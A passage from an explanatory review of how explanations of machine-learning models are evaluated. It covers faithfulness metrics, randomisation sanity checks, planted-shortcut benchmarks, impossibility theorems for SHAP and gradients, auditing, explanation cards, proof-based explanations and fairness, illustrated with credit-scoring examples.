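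A constructed example doesn't show how often such conflicts happen in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports how often two faithfulness metrics conflicted on explanations that language models wrote in words. On a set of commonsense questions, the metrics gave opposite results for 48 per cent of explanations, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50 per cent expected if each result were a coin toss.

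Researchers also use the same name for different measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on whether the predicted class changes, regardless of how far the probability moves, and a high sufficiency value is good. Sarpong and Commey list another version of faithfulness, which checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between two outputs. SHAP passes that check by construction, but so would a list that attributed the refused applicant's entire 0.375 to card use.

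### What is the explanation supposed to mean?

Shanklin and colleagues respond by writing the measures in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, ℓ grades the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the grades. They rewrite eight published measures in this way, including these five:

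| Measure | Comparison | Favourable response | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Score changes as the attributions predict | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by baseline values | Bigger drops for sets with bigger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Score falls | One comparison |
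| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features disturbed | Score moves in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale deleted | Score stays high | One comparison |

If removing a supposedly important feature raises the model's score, the explanation does worse on comprehensiveness but better on the prediction gap.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness differ because everyone shares a general idea of accuracy that is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation means. They contrast this with two other possibilities, that people have rival ideas of faithfulness or that they measure the same quantity with different errors. For example, the rationale "short history and high card use" could mean that the refusal depended on those two facts, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those two facts were enough for a refusal,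 which sufficiency tests. The reader can't tell which from the list alone. In their view, the setting has to justify the choice, through the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose and the purposes of disclosing it. Applying this to US credit notices, they find good grounds for comparing refused applicants with people near the approval threshold, but no settled way to rank reasons that act jointly.

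The framework resolves the disagreement when an explanation has one clear purpose. An engineer who wants to know which part of an image to remove to stop an error needs a measure of dependence and can ignore sufficiency. When an explanation has several purposes, people can still disagree about which should take priority. A company could also compute all eight measures and then argue that its setting justifies the one on which it did best. Requiring it to commit to a measure beforehand would help prevent this.

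Moving the disagreement is still useful, since a regulator or a judge can debate what a notice should tell people, and few could debate correlations and means. But the diagnosis is slightly oversimplified, because the framework allows only measures that grade an explanation by the model's outputs on altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation has to describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight measures, and that dispute would be about the concept of faithfulness itself. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such rival conceptions are possible, and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

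### Inputs that never occur

Every measure so far requires the tester to delete or alter part of the input, and there is often no natural way to do this. A tester who wants to remove a credit history has to put something in its place, and the result may be an applicant with no income and a large mortgage. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and covering part of a photograph leaves a grey square. If the training data contained nothing similar, the model's score may fall just because the input is unfamiliar, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the explanation found something important. Conversely, three words may contain everything the model used and still score badly on sufficiency because they don't form a sentence.

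One remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, eyes and wings. The FunnyBirds training images include birds with parts removed, so a model trained on them has already seen birds without wings. Only someone who controls the training can do this, and a lender that retrained its credit model this way would be testing a different model from the one that refused people.

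Another remedy is to make small changes that are certain to be valid. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divide each feature's range into a hundred steps and lower one feature by one step. The altered input stays within the valid range, but the test covers only small changes, a limitation that gradients share.

A tester can also delete the features, retrain the model without them and see how much accuracy it loses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that this test will reject a correct explanation if the original model used one feature and the retrained model does equally well with another. They also give a case in which deletion misleads even though every input is realistic. When either of two facts is enough for the output, deleting only one changes nothing, so that fact looks useless.

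Deletion scores still carry some information. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes grading measures by their "diagnosticity", the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Since nobody knows which of two serious explanations is more faithful, in practice the test compares real explanations with random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best on this test. This is a low bar, because a measure can be good at spotting random explanations and still not help in choosing between SHAP and LIME.

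### Comparing methods with one another

When no measure is clearly right, an obvious check is to run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had run into disagreements. The interviewees were concerned when methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed.

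Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One contained records on criminal defendants, labelled by a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly reversed order (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On news articles, the methods usually put the same word in the same position for less than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both worked with large patches, but two gradient-based methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

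The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they compute different things. Agreement is only weak evidence that their explanations are true. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them, and the developer can set how much they agree. Some of that agreement may come from accurate explanations, since the methods have less to disagree about when a model's behaviour is simpler. But a tester who sees only matching explanations can't tell whether they match because they are true.

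### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and keeps the input the same. If a heat map doesn't change, it can't have reflected anything the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of image classifiers, including a large one trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, layer by layer from the output down to the input. In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks memorised with over 95 per cent accuracy. Plain gradients changed in both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map however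 many layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

After many layers had been randomised, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of the bird, although the signs of the attributions had lost their relation to the original almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible whatever the gradients are. Anyone judging the map by eye would have accepted it, even though the network no longer worked.

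Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a method could respond to every change in the weights and still describe them wrongly. Whether a method fails also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for the random one.

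Researchers have since applied the idea to the internal states of language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They had a second language model describe what each feature responded to, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the feature was active. The scores were often similar for the trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes, but the features differed. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the later layers of the trained models had features that responded to a wider range. So the autoencoders may have described both kinds of network correctly, but a high score does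 not by itself show that the features reflect something the model learned.

Other scores distinguish trained from random models better. *SAEBench* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on a real model beat those trained on a random one on most metrics that use labelled concepts. Part of that gap comes from the models rather than the autoencoders, because probes applied directly to the internal state were also more accurate on the trained model (94 per cent against 84).

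Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. The restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting named concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour. In one restricted version, features could still move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting directions, so some learning was possible. Even so, it's hard to cite any of these scores as proof that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

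### Planting the answer

The most direct test is to build a model whose reasons are known and see whether the explanation method finds them. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, did this by training models so that the relative importance of features was known, and found some methods more prone than others to highlight features that didn't matter. But it is easy to misjudge what such a model has learned. If the dogs in its training images always appear against one background, the model may use the background or just the dog.

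Zhou and colleagues closed that loophole by taking photographs of similar bird species and reassigning the labels by coin toss, so that the birds themselves gave no information about the label. They then altered only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Any model with high accuracy therefore had to be using the alteration. Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and for those nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in altered regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. Random attribution would have placed 40 per cent there. The methods were also often better at showing that a model had used the presence of a watermark than that it had used its absence.

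The results were worse in the text experiment. The researchers labelled beer reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the model could reach its 97 per cent accuracy only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the total attention weight. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that people often read as a measure of each word's importance.

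A method's reputation was a poor guide to whether it would pass such tests. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted words in the training data of text classifiers that gave away the correct label, and found that versions of methods that earlier work had dismissed could identify those words better than the recommended methods.

In the newest benchmark, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods on bird silhouettes, time series and data in tables, and none was consistently close to the known answer. Five of them took part in both the table and the silhouette tests, including DeepLIFT, which works back through the network from the output and compares the input with a baseline:

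| Method | Tables: overlap with the known answer | Silhouettes: overlap | Silhouettes: telling relevant from irrelevant areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| SHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

An overlap of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0.5 in the last column is no better than chance. On silhouettes, LIME ranks last on one measure and first on the other. It starts by dividing the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but then it gives the wrong weights to the parts of the bird.

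The gradient's 0.98 on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the "known answer" there is the drop in the model's score when one feature goes down by one step, which is very nearly what a gradient is. For silhouettes, the known answer is the drop from removing one part, which is a comprehensiveness score for that part. Defining the answer in these benchmarks therefore involves choosing what an explanation means, and the measures differ on that same choice. Zhou and colleagues' design mostly avoids this problem because it only requires the attribution to fall in the right region, however the method distributes it within that region.

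Planted tests can also fail simply because the model never responded to the planted cause. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a sensible precaution for SHAP values computed on a language model's internal features. The test deletes the one emotional word in a sentence and checks that the model's output moved in the expected direction before grading the attributions. Without that check, a low score could reflect either a bad attribution method or a test too insensitive to detect a good one.

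An attribution cannot show every cause of a model's output. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the model learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. When shown a sheep without the patch, it often answered "cow", and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The cause of the error was the missing patch, and finding it required looking at the training data.

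Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method on a model trained with altered data before using it on their real model. A lender could copy its loan records, randomise the repayment outcomes, tie them to something arbitrary such as the branch that took the application, and train a model on the altered copy. If SHAP doesn't rank the branch as the most important feature, the lender shouldn't rely on it to expose a similar shortcut in the real model. Success would show that SHAP can find one kind of cause in one kind of model. In the bird experiments, even SHAP's success depended heavily on which alteration the researchers had made.

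## What can be concluded from a true explanation?

The two credit models with identical SHAP values showed that an explanation can be true to a model without being enough to predict its decision on the next applicant. Günther and colleagues work out when this happens in general, and find that it depends less on the explanation method than on how complicated the model might be.

### Two sets of models

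Let 𝓕 be the set of models that the lender might be using, such as all decision trees. The real model is *f*, the explained case is *x*₀, and *E* is the explanation. The prediction narrows 𝓕 to the first set below, and the explanation narrows it further to the second:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

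A true explanation can rule out some models, but they may not be models that anyone cares about ruling out. For example, a decision tree has the same output throughout each of its final branches, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at an input *x*₀ excludes only trees with a split exactly at *x*₀, and moving such a split very slightly would leave the output unchanged for every other case in a dataset.

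An explanation is therefore informative only if there is some chance of drawing a random sample of other cases on which 𝓕_explain can produce fewer patterns of output than 𝓕_predict. This condition is easy to meet, since a restriction in one tiny region around the applicant is enough. An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but does not meet it.

The main theorems concern tabular data with continuous features. The middle column below shows where the method is uninformative for every model in the class and almost every case.

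| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | Functions whose slopes are limited and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
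| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions, differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, continuous functions, differentiable functions |

A weak counterfactual is any case with a different decision, and a strong counterfactual is the closest such case. Wachter and colleagues intended their "closest possible world" to be strong. In practice, software searches for a nearby case without proving that none is nearer, so its counterfactuals are weak. If the £45,000 income in their example is a weak counterfactual, the applicant knows the decision at exactly £45,000 and nothing about £46,000. For functions with limited slopes, a weak counterfactual becomes informative if the score there is also reported. If the counterfactual is strong, the applicant also knows that the lender refuses everyone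 closer to their own position, but still has no guarantee of approval at £46,000.

The proof for SHAP and deep trees shows that two trees can give an applicant the same score and the same SHAP values but treat everyone in a random sample of other people differently. Apart from the overall average score, SHAP values depend only on cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. When features are continuous, a random sample almost certainly contains no such cases. One can therefore draw a box around each person in the sample, small enough to avoid all the cases that SHAP uses, and set the tree's output inside it to any value. This shifts the overall average, but changing the output in one more box elsewhere restores it, so the applicant's score and SHAP values stay the same.

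Real credit files don't quite fit the assumption, because many fields are yes-or-no answers or small whole numbers, so other applicants share values with the one being explained. In the two-feature credit model, this overlap was enough for the SHAP values to exclude some rivals.

Additive models sum a separate contribution from each feature, so each SHAP value is exactly that feature's contribution minus its average. Even in what should be the best case for SHAP, it is uninformative if the contributions can be arbitrarily jagged, because knowing what an age of 43 adds to the score doesn't reveal what 44 adds.

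Collecting more explanations doesn't help either, as long as their number is finite. But "uninformative" here means only that the recipient can't exclude anything with certainty. Someone who thinks lenders rarely use trees with a separate box for each applicant can still learn something from SHAP. What they learn depends on that belief about the lender's model, which the explanation does nothing to support. Günther and colleagues leave a definition based on probabilities to future work.

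### A slope and a limit on curvature

An example with one feature, debt, shows what knowledge is missing. A lender approves applicants whose score is positive. One applicant has a score of 0.2, and the slope at that point is −0.3 per unit of debt, so the score initially falls as debt rises. If the model were linear, one more unit of debt would lower the score to −0.1 and the lender would refuse the applicant.

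But the model could also be

$$f(x) = 0.2 - 0.003\,\sin(100x)$$

The lender's score has a slope of −0.3 at 0, as reported, but it always stays between 0.197 and 0.203, so the lender approves everyone regardless of debt. Without a limit on curvature, the slope at 0 doesn't determine the decision one unit away.

Now suppose the recipient knows that the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, is never larger than β in size. Then the score can't stray far from the straight line:

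$$\left|f(x) - (0.2 - 0.3x)\right| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}x^2$$

With β = 0.1, the score one unit away lies between −0.15 and −0.05, so the decision must change. The same bound guarantees approval up to about 0.60 units away and refusal from about 0.77 to 5.2 units. Between those ranges, and beyond the second, either decision is possible. With β = 0.3, the score one unit away could lie anywhere between −0.25 and 0.05, so the slope no longer determines the decision there.

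Limiting the slope alone wouldn't have worked, since the wavy model is never steeper than 0.3. A lender would need to know a limit on how fast the slope changes, and to justify that limit with something other than the explanation. Many neural networks have no such limit, because the ReLU function makes their slope jump at some points. A provider could instead state how much the gradient varies within a given distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that this is enough to make the gradient informative when slopes are limited.

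### Attributions as a test of one feature

Most people want an explanation to answer a narrower question. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and an engineer whether the model responds to a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats such a question as a test between two hypotheses, for instance that the score rises with income for applicants similar to this one, or that it falls. The user chooses between them based on the attribution.

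Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over a reference population. A linear method treats each feature on its own when the model has no interactions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For any test that uses only such an attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

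Specificity is the test's lowest chance of answering "rises" across all models whose output rises in the specified way, and sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "falls" across all models whose output falls in the specified way. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no test based on the attribution has a better guarantee.

When a model uses a single feature, an applicant's SHAP value is their score minus the average score. Changing the model's scores for people far from the applicant changes the average, and so the SHAP value, without changing the model near the applicant. Two models can therefore be adjusted far from the applicant until their SHAP values match, even if near the applicant the score rises with the feature in one model and falls in the other.

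This argument assumes that the feature takes a continuous range of values around the applicant, that the reference population includes some cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition. If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and the attributions answer the question correctly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead.

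A guarantee must hold even for the worst model in the set, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and checked whether the attribution had indicated the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

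SHAP's partial success with planted watermarks in Zhou and colleagues' experiments doesn't contradict this. Those experiments measured how much attribution went to a large region that the model had to be using, which is a different task from predicting how the output responds to one pixel or telling an applicant which way to change a feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the direct alternative of deciding what the question is and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. This still requires outside knowledge of a limit on how fast the output can change between the inputs tested. In their example, ten pixels might form a watermark, and the model's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would then detect a dependence of a specified size over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of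 features varied together.

### Checking explanations from outside

An applicant can't run the lender's model 20,000 times, but perhaps many applicants could pool their decisions and explanations and check them against one another. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data this would take.

In this auditing setup, a local explanation is a region around the applicant together with a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. Anchors fits this definition directly, and LIME and gradients fit it with some interpretation. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the cases in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how often explanations are bad, but sees only a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each.

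The quantity that matters is the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. If the sample size *n* satisfies

$$n \le \frac{a}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1 - b\epsilon}$$

then for any auditing procedure there is some model, with some set of explanations, on which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Here ε is the larger of the two error margins that the auditor will tolerate, and *a* and *b* are constants. For small errors, the bound grows roughly as 1/λ. A second theorem shows that, for fixed tolerances, data roughly in proportion to 1/λ is also enough.

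To test a rule, an auditor needs other cases inside its region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, an auditor with 100,000 random applications has only about a 10% chance of finding one there. Regions can easily be this small. In an example built from three concentric spheres, any linear explanation of a case on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

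The lower bound assumes yes-or-no decisions, at least one continuous feature, small error tolerances and an even smaller locality. It doesn't cover SHAP, which gives values without a region or a rule. It is also a worst-case result, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors on tabular data with few features can be auditable. Still, they conclude that groups of users can never guarantee trust in a model, and that an auditor needs more access to it. Passing their audit wouldn't be enough either, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in some other way.

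The formula and list of scores that the expert wanted in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case would be much easier to check. A formula applies to the whole population, so it can be checked against every score on the list.

### Explanations that state where they hold

The negative results suggest that providers should report each explanation together with the region in which it holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this on a plain-language card that also states which conclusions to avoid. The paper includes one card for a refused loan and one for a medical prediction, and the two offer quite different levels of assurance.

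In the loan example, a decision tree trained on German credit records refuses an applicant who has no savings. The counterfactual is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this remains valid if the applicant saves more, as long as they don't open a checking account. Changes to their housing make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might.

The provider can work all this out from the tree. A search program finds the counterfactual, which falls in one of the tree's final branches. Each split leading to that branch adds a condition, such as savings above a threshold, and together the conditions form a box. The tree has a single output for the whole box, so it approves everyone inside. To find out who else could use the same advice, the provider shifts the box back by the suggested change and keeps the part that overlaps with the refused applicant's own branch. The tree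 currently refuses everyone in the overlap but would approve them all if they made the change.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a region of this kind is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. Adding only that "more savings would also work" isn't enough, because this describes a single line through the space of applicants, and a random applicant has zero probability of lying on it.

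The medical card helps a doctor interpret SHAP values from a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a plot of many patients shows that SHAP values for age rise with age. This doesn't establish that the model would consider this patient riskier if he were older. For one patient, the prediction fell with age even though the SHAP values of similar patients rose. The SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age, and the plot for age doesn't show them.

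To make the card, the provider takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, varies each one's age within the local range, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the plot roughly as the effect of age only if the lines are close together. For a random forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth, they were far apart, so the card showed that the plot was useless for this purpose.

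This is a sensible check, but the dotted lines cover only the patients tested. Another patient in the same region, with a combination of features that none of the 50 had, could fall outside them. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values become informative when they vary by less than a stated amount throughout a region, but testing 50 neighbours can't establish that they vary that little. The loan card avoids this gap because its region comes from the model's structure, which was possible because the model was a single tree. In a forest, the provider would have to intersect one box from every tree, and the resulting region could be too small to be useful. The cards have not yet been tested in user studies.

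### Proof instead of sampling

Logic-based explanations offer the loan card's kind of guarantee for other models. Such an explanation, also called an abductive or sufficient explanation, is a set *S* of features that fixes the decision:

$$\text{for every } x' \in \Omega: \quad \text{if } x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } f(x') \text{ gives the same decision as } f(x)$$

Ω is the region of inputs that the guarantee covers. It resembles an anchor with a precision of 1, but Anchors estimates precision from samples, whereas here a program proves the claim for every input in the region.

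In the two-feature credit model, an applicant with a long history and low card use has a risk of 0.1. The long history alone guarantees approval, because the risk is then 0.1 or 0.2, depending on card use. Low card use alone also guarantees it, because the risk is then 0.1 or 0.3, depending on history. The approval therefore has two correct explanations with no feature in common, and *Slice and Explain* (2026) notes that one case can have several. A lender that reports only the long history hasn't lied, but the applicant may wrongly infer that card use doesn't matter.

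The standard procedure starts with all the features in *S* and removes them one at a time. After each removal, a verification program checks whether the guarantee still holds, and if it doesn't, the feature goes back in. Separate checks don't show that several features can be removed together. In the example, the guarantee holds if either feature varies while the other stays fixed, but the lender may refuse if both vary. The procedure ends with a minimal explanation, from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A different order of removal may lead to a shorter one.

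Each of these checks can be very slow for a neural network, and the number of checks needed to find the shortest explanation can grow exponentially with the number of features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes the task manageable by replacing the network's exact output with upper and lower bounds that are easier to compute. The bounds never wrongly show that a decision can't change, but they can fail to show it when it's true, so the method sometimes keeps features it could have dropped. The method produced explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small colour photographs, where exact methods were too slow.

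How useful a guarantee is depends on which inputs it covers. *Slice and Explain* lets the features outside the explanation take any value in their ranges, whereas *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) lets them move only within a set distance of the original input. The second guarantee is easier to prove but covers fewer inputs. For a photograph, it may cover slight noise in the pixels but no other photograph that a camera would take. For a credit file, the full ranges include combinations of values that no applicant could have, and covering them can make the explanation longer than necessary.

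The proofs take much less computation when the model has a simpler structure. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that compute a separate contribution from each feature and add them up. Suppose an applicant's score is 1, approval requires at least 0, and changing three features within the allowed region could lower the score by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. If only the first two vary, the score stays at 0.3 or above, but if the third varies too, it could fall to −0.6. The shortest explanation is therefore the third feature alone, because fixing it is enough to guarantee approval within that region. In a network where features interact, the worst cases can't simply be added up like this.

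### Models that need no separate explanation

If explanations become informative only when the model is simple, the lender could instead use a simple model and publish it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this approach in 2019. She called on people to stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong", a phrase quoted by Günther and colleagues. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, but one that doesn't is wrong for some people, who have no way of knowing that they are affected. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the actual rule it uses to make decisions.

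Rudin finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features, so she disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate on such data. She reasons that many different models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This makes a simple, accurate model worth looking for, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given dataset.

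*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) supports Rudin's claim about tables. Its model predicted which pneumonia patients would die by adding up readable curves for single features and some pairs of features, and it was about as accurate as a random forest. One hospital dataset can't show that the same is true in lending, but a lender can check by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy on held-back cases. Rudin's claim doesn't extend to camera images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short list of rules about pixels won't find a pedestrian.

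Readability also comes in degrees. A tree of depth 10, like the one behind another of the explanation cards, can have 1,024 final branches. A reader can follow any single path through it, but few people could keep the whole rule in mind. People can misread even additive models. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, which uses a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, small changes in either of two features can reverse a positive output, although someone looking at the curves might conclude that a third feature is enough to secure it. Curves plotted from sampled points can also miss a narrow dip, which is one reason to use proofs even on a readable model.

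A rule can be bad even when everyone reads it correctly. The pneumonia model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed that care. The pattern was visible in the model, but recognising the danger took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma patients.

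## Can an explanation show that a model is fair?

As with the pneumonia model, part of the evidence about fairness lies outside the model, and how much depends on the question. One question is whether the model uses a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the law forbids or limits as a basis for treating people differently. Another is whether it uses proxies for that attribute, and a third is whether its results are fair by a stated criterion. People often answer one of these questions and report the result as an answer to another.

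### One rule, two groups

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with a short credit history and approves everyone else. In group A, 40 per cent of applicants have a short history, and in group B, 80 per cent do. The model has no input for group membership, so an attribution method would correctly give group membership zero attribution. Yet the model approves 60 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, which violates demographic parity.

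Whether the lender also breaches equal opportunity depends on who would repay. Take 100 applicants from each group. In group A, the 60 people approved are exactly the ones who would repay. For group B, here are two possibilities:

| | Group A | Group B, if 20 would repay | Group B, if 40 would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of good payers approved | 100% | 100% | 50% |
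| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 0% | 0% | 25% |

If only the 20 approved people in group B would repay, equal opportunity holds. If another 20 would also repay but were rejected because of their short credit histories, it fails. The model and the applicants' files are the same in both cases, so any explanation of the model is the same too, whether it is a SHAP value, a counterfactual, a formal proof or the published rule itself.

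The lender couldn't see the difference in its own accounts either. Everyone it approved repays, in both groups and in both cases, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that the outcomes needed to test equal opportunity can be difficult or impossible to collect.

### When the model doesn't use the attribute

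Leaving protected attributes out of a model is known as fairness through unawareness. ACPR's *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a July 2026 discussion paper from the French supervisor of banks and insurers, says this has long been the dominant approach in finance. Explanations seem able to verify it, since a tool such as SHAP can report how much weight the model gives to sex or race.

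Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) object in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* that low importance for the protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for group fairness. The lender above shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary because a lender might have to treat short histories differently in each group to approve equal shares of both. An accurate explanation would then give group membership a large weight. Using the attribute can also make predictions more accurate for a disadvantaged group. For example, if only some college applicants can afford test preparation and repeat attempts, the same test score may indicate different ability in different groups.

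Mougan and colleagues prove that, in the simple case of a linear model with independent features, the SHAP values of the protected attribute are all zero if and only if the model satisfies demographic parity. The result fails once features depend on each other, as they nearly always do in real credit files.

In their counterexample, a permitted feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and a protected feature is its square, so half the people have a protected value of 4 and half have 1. If the model's score is just the permitted feature, the protected feature's SHAP value is zero for everybody. This is true even for the version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features, because the permitted feature averages zero in both groups. But a lender that approved scores above 1.5 would approve half of the people with a protected value of 4 and nobody with a value of 1.

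*FairLint-DL* (2026) found a similar pattern in a neural network it trained on Adult, a standard dataset of real census records on income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564. This ratio compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction, and equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

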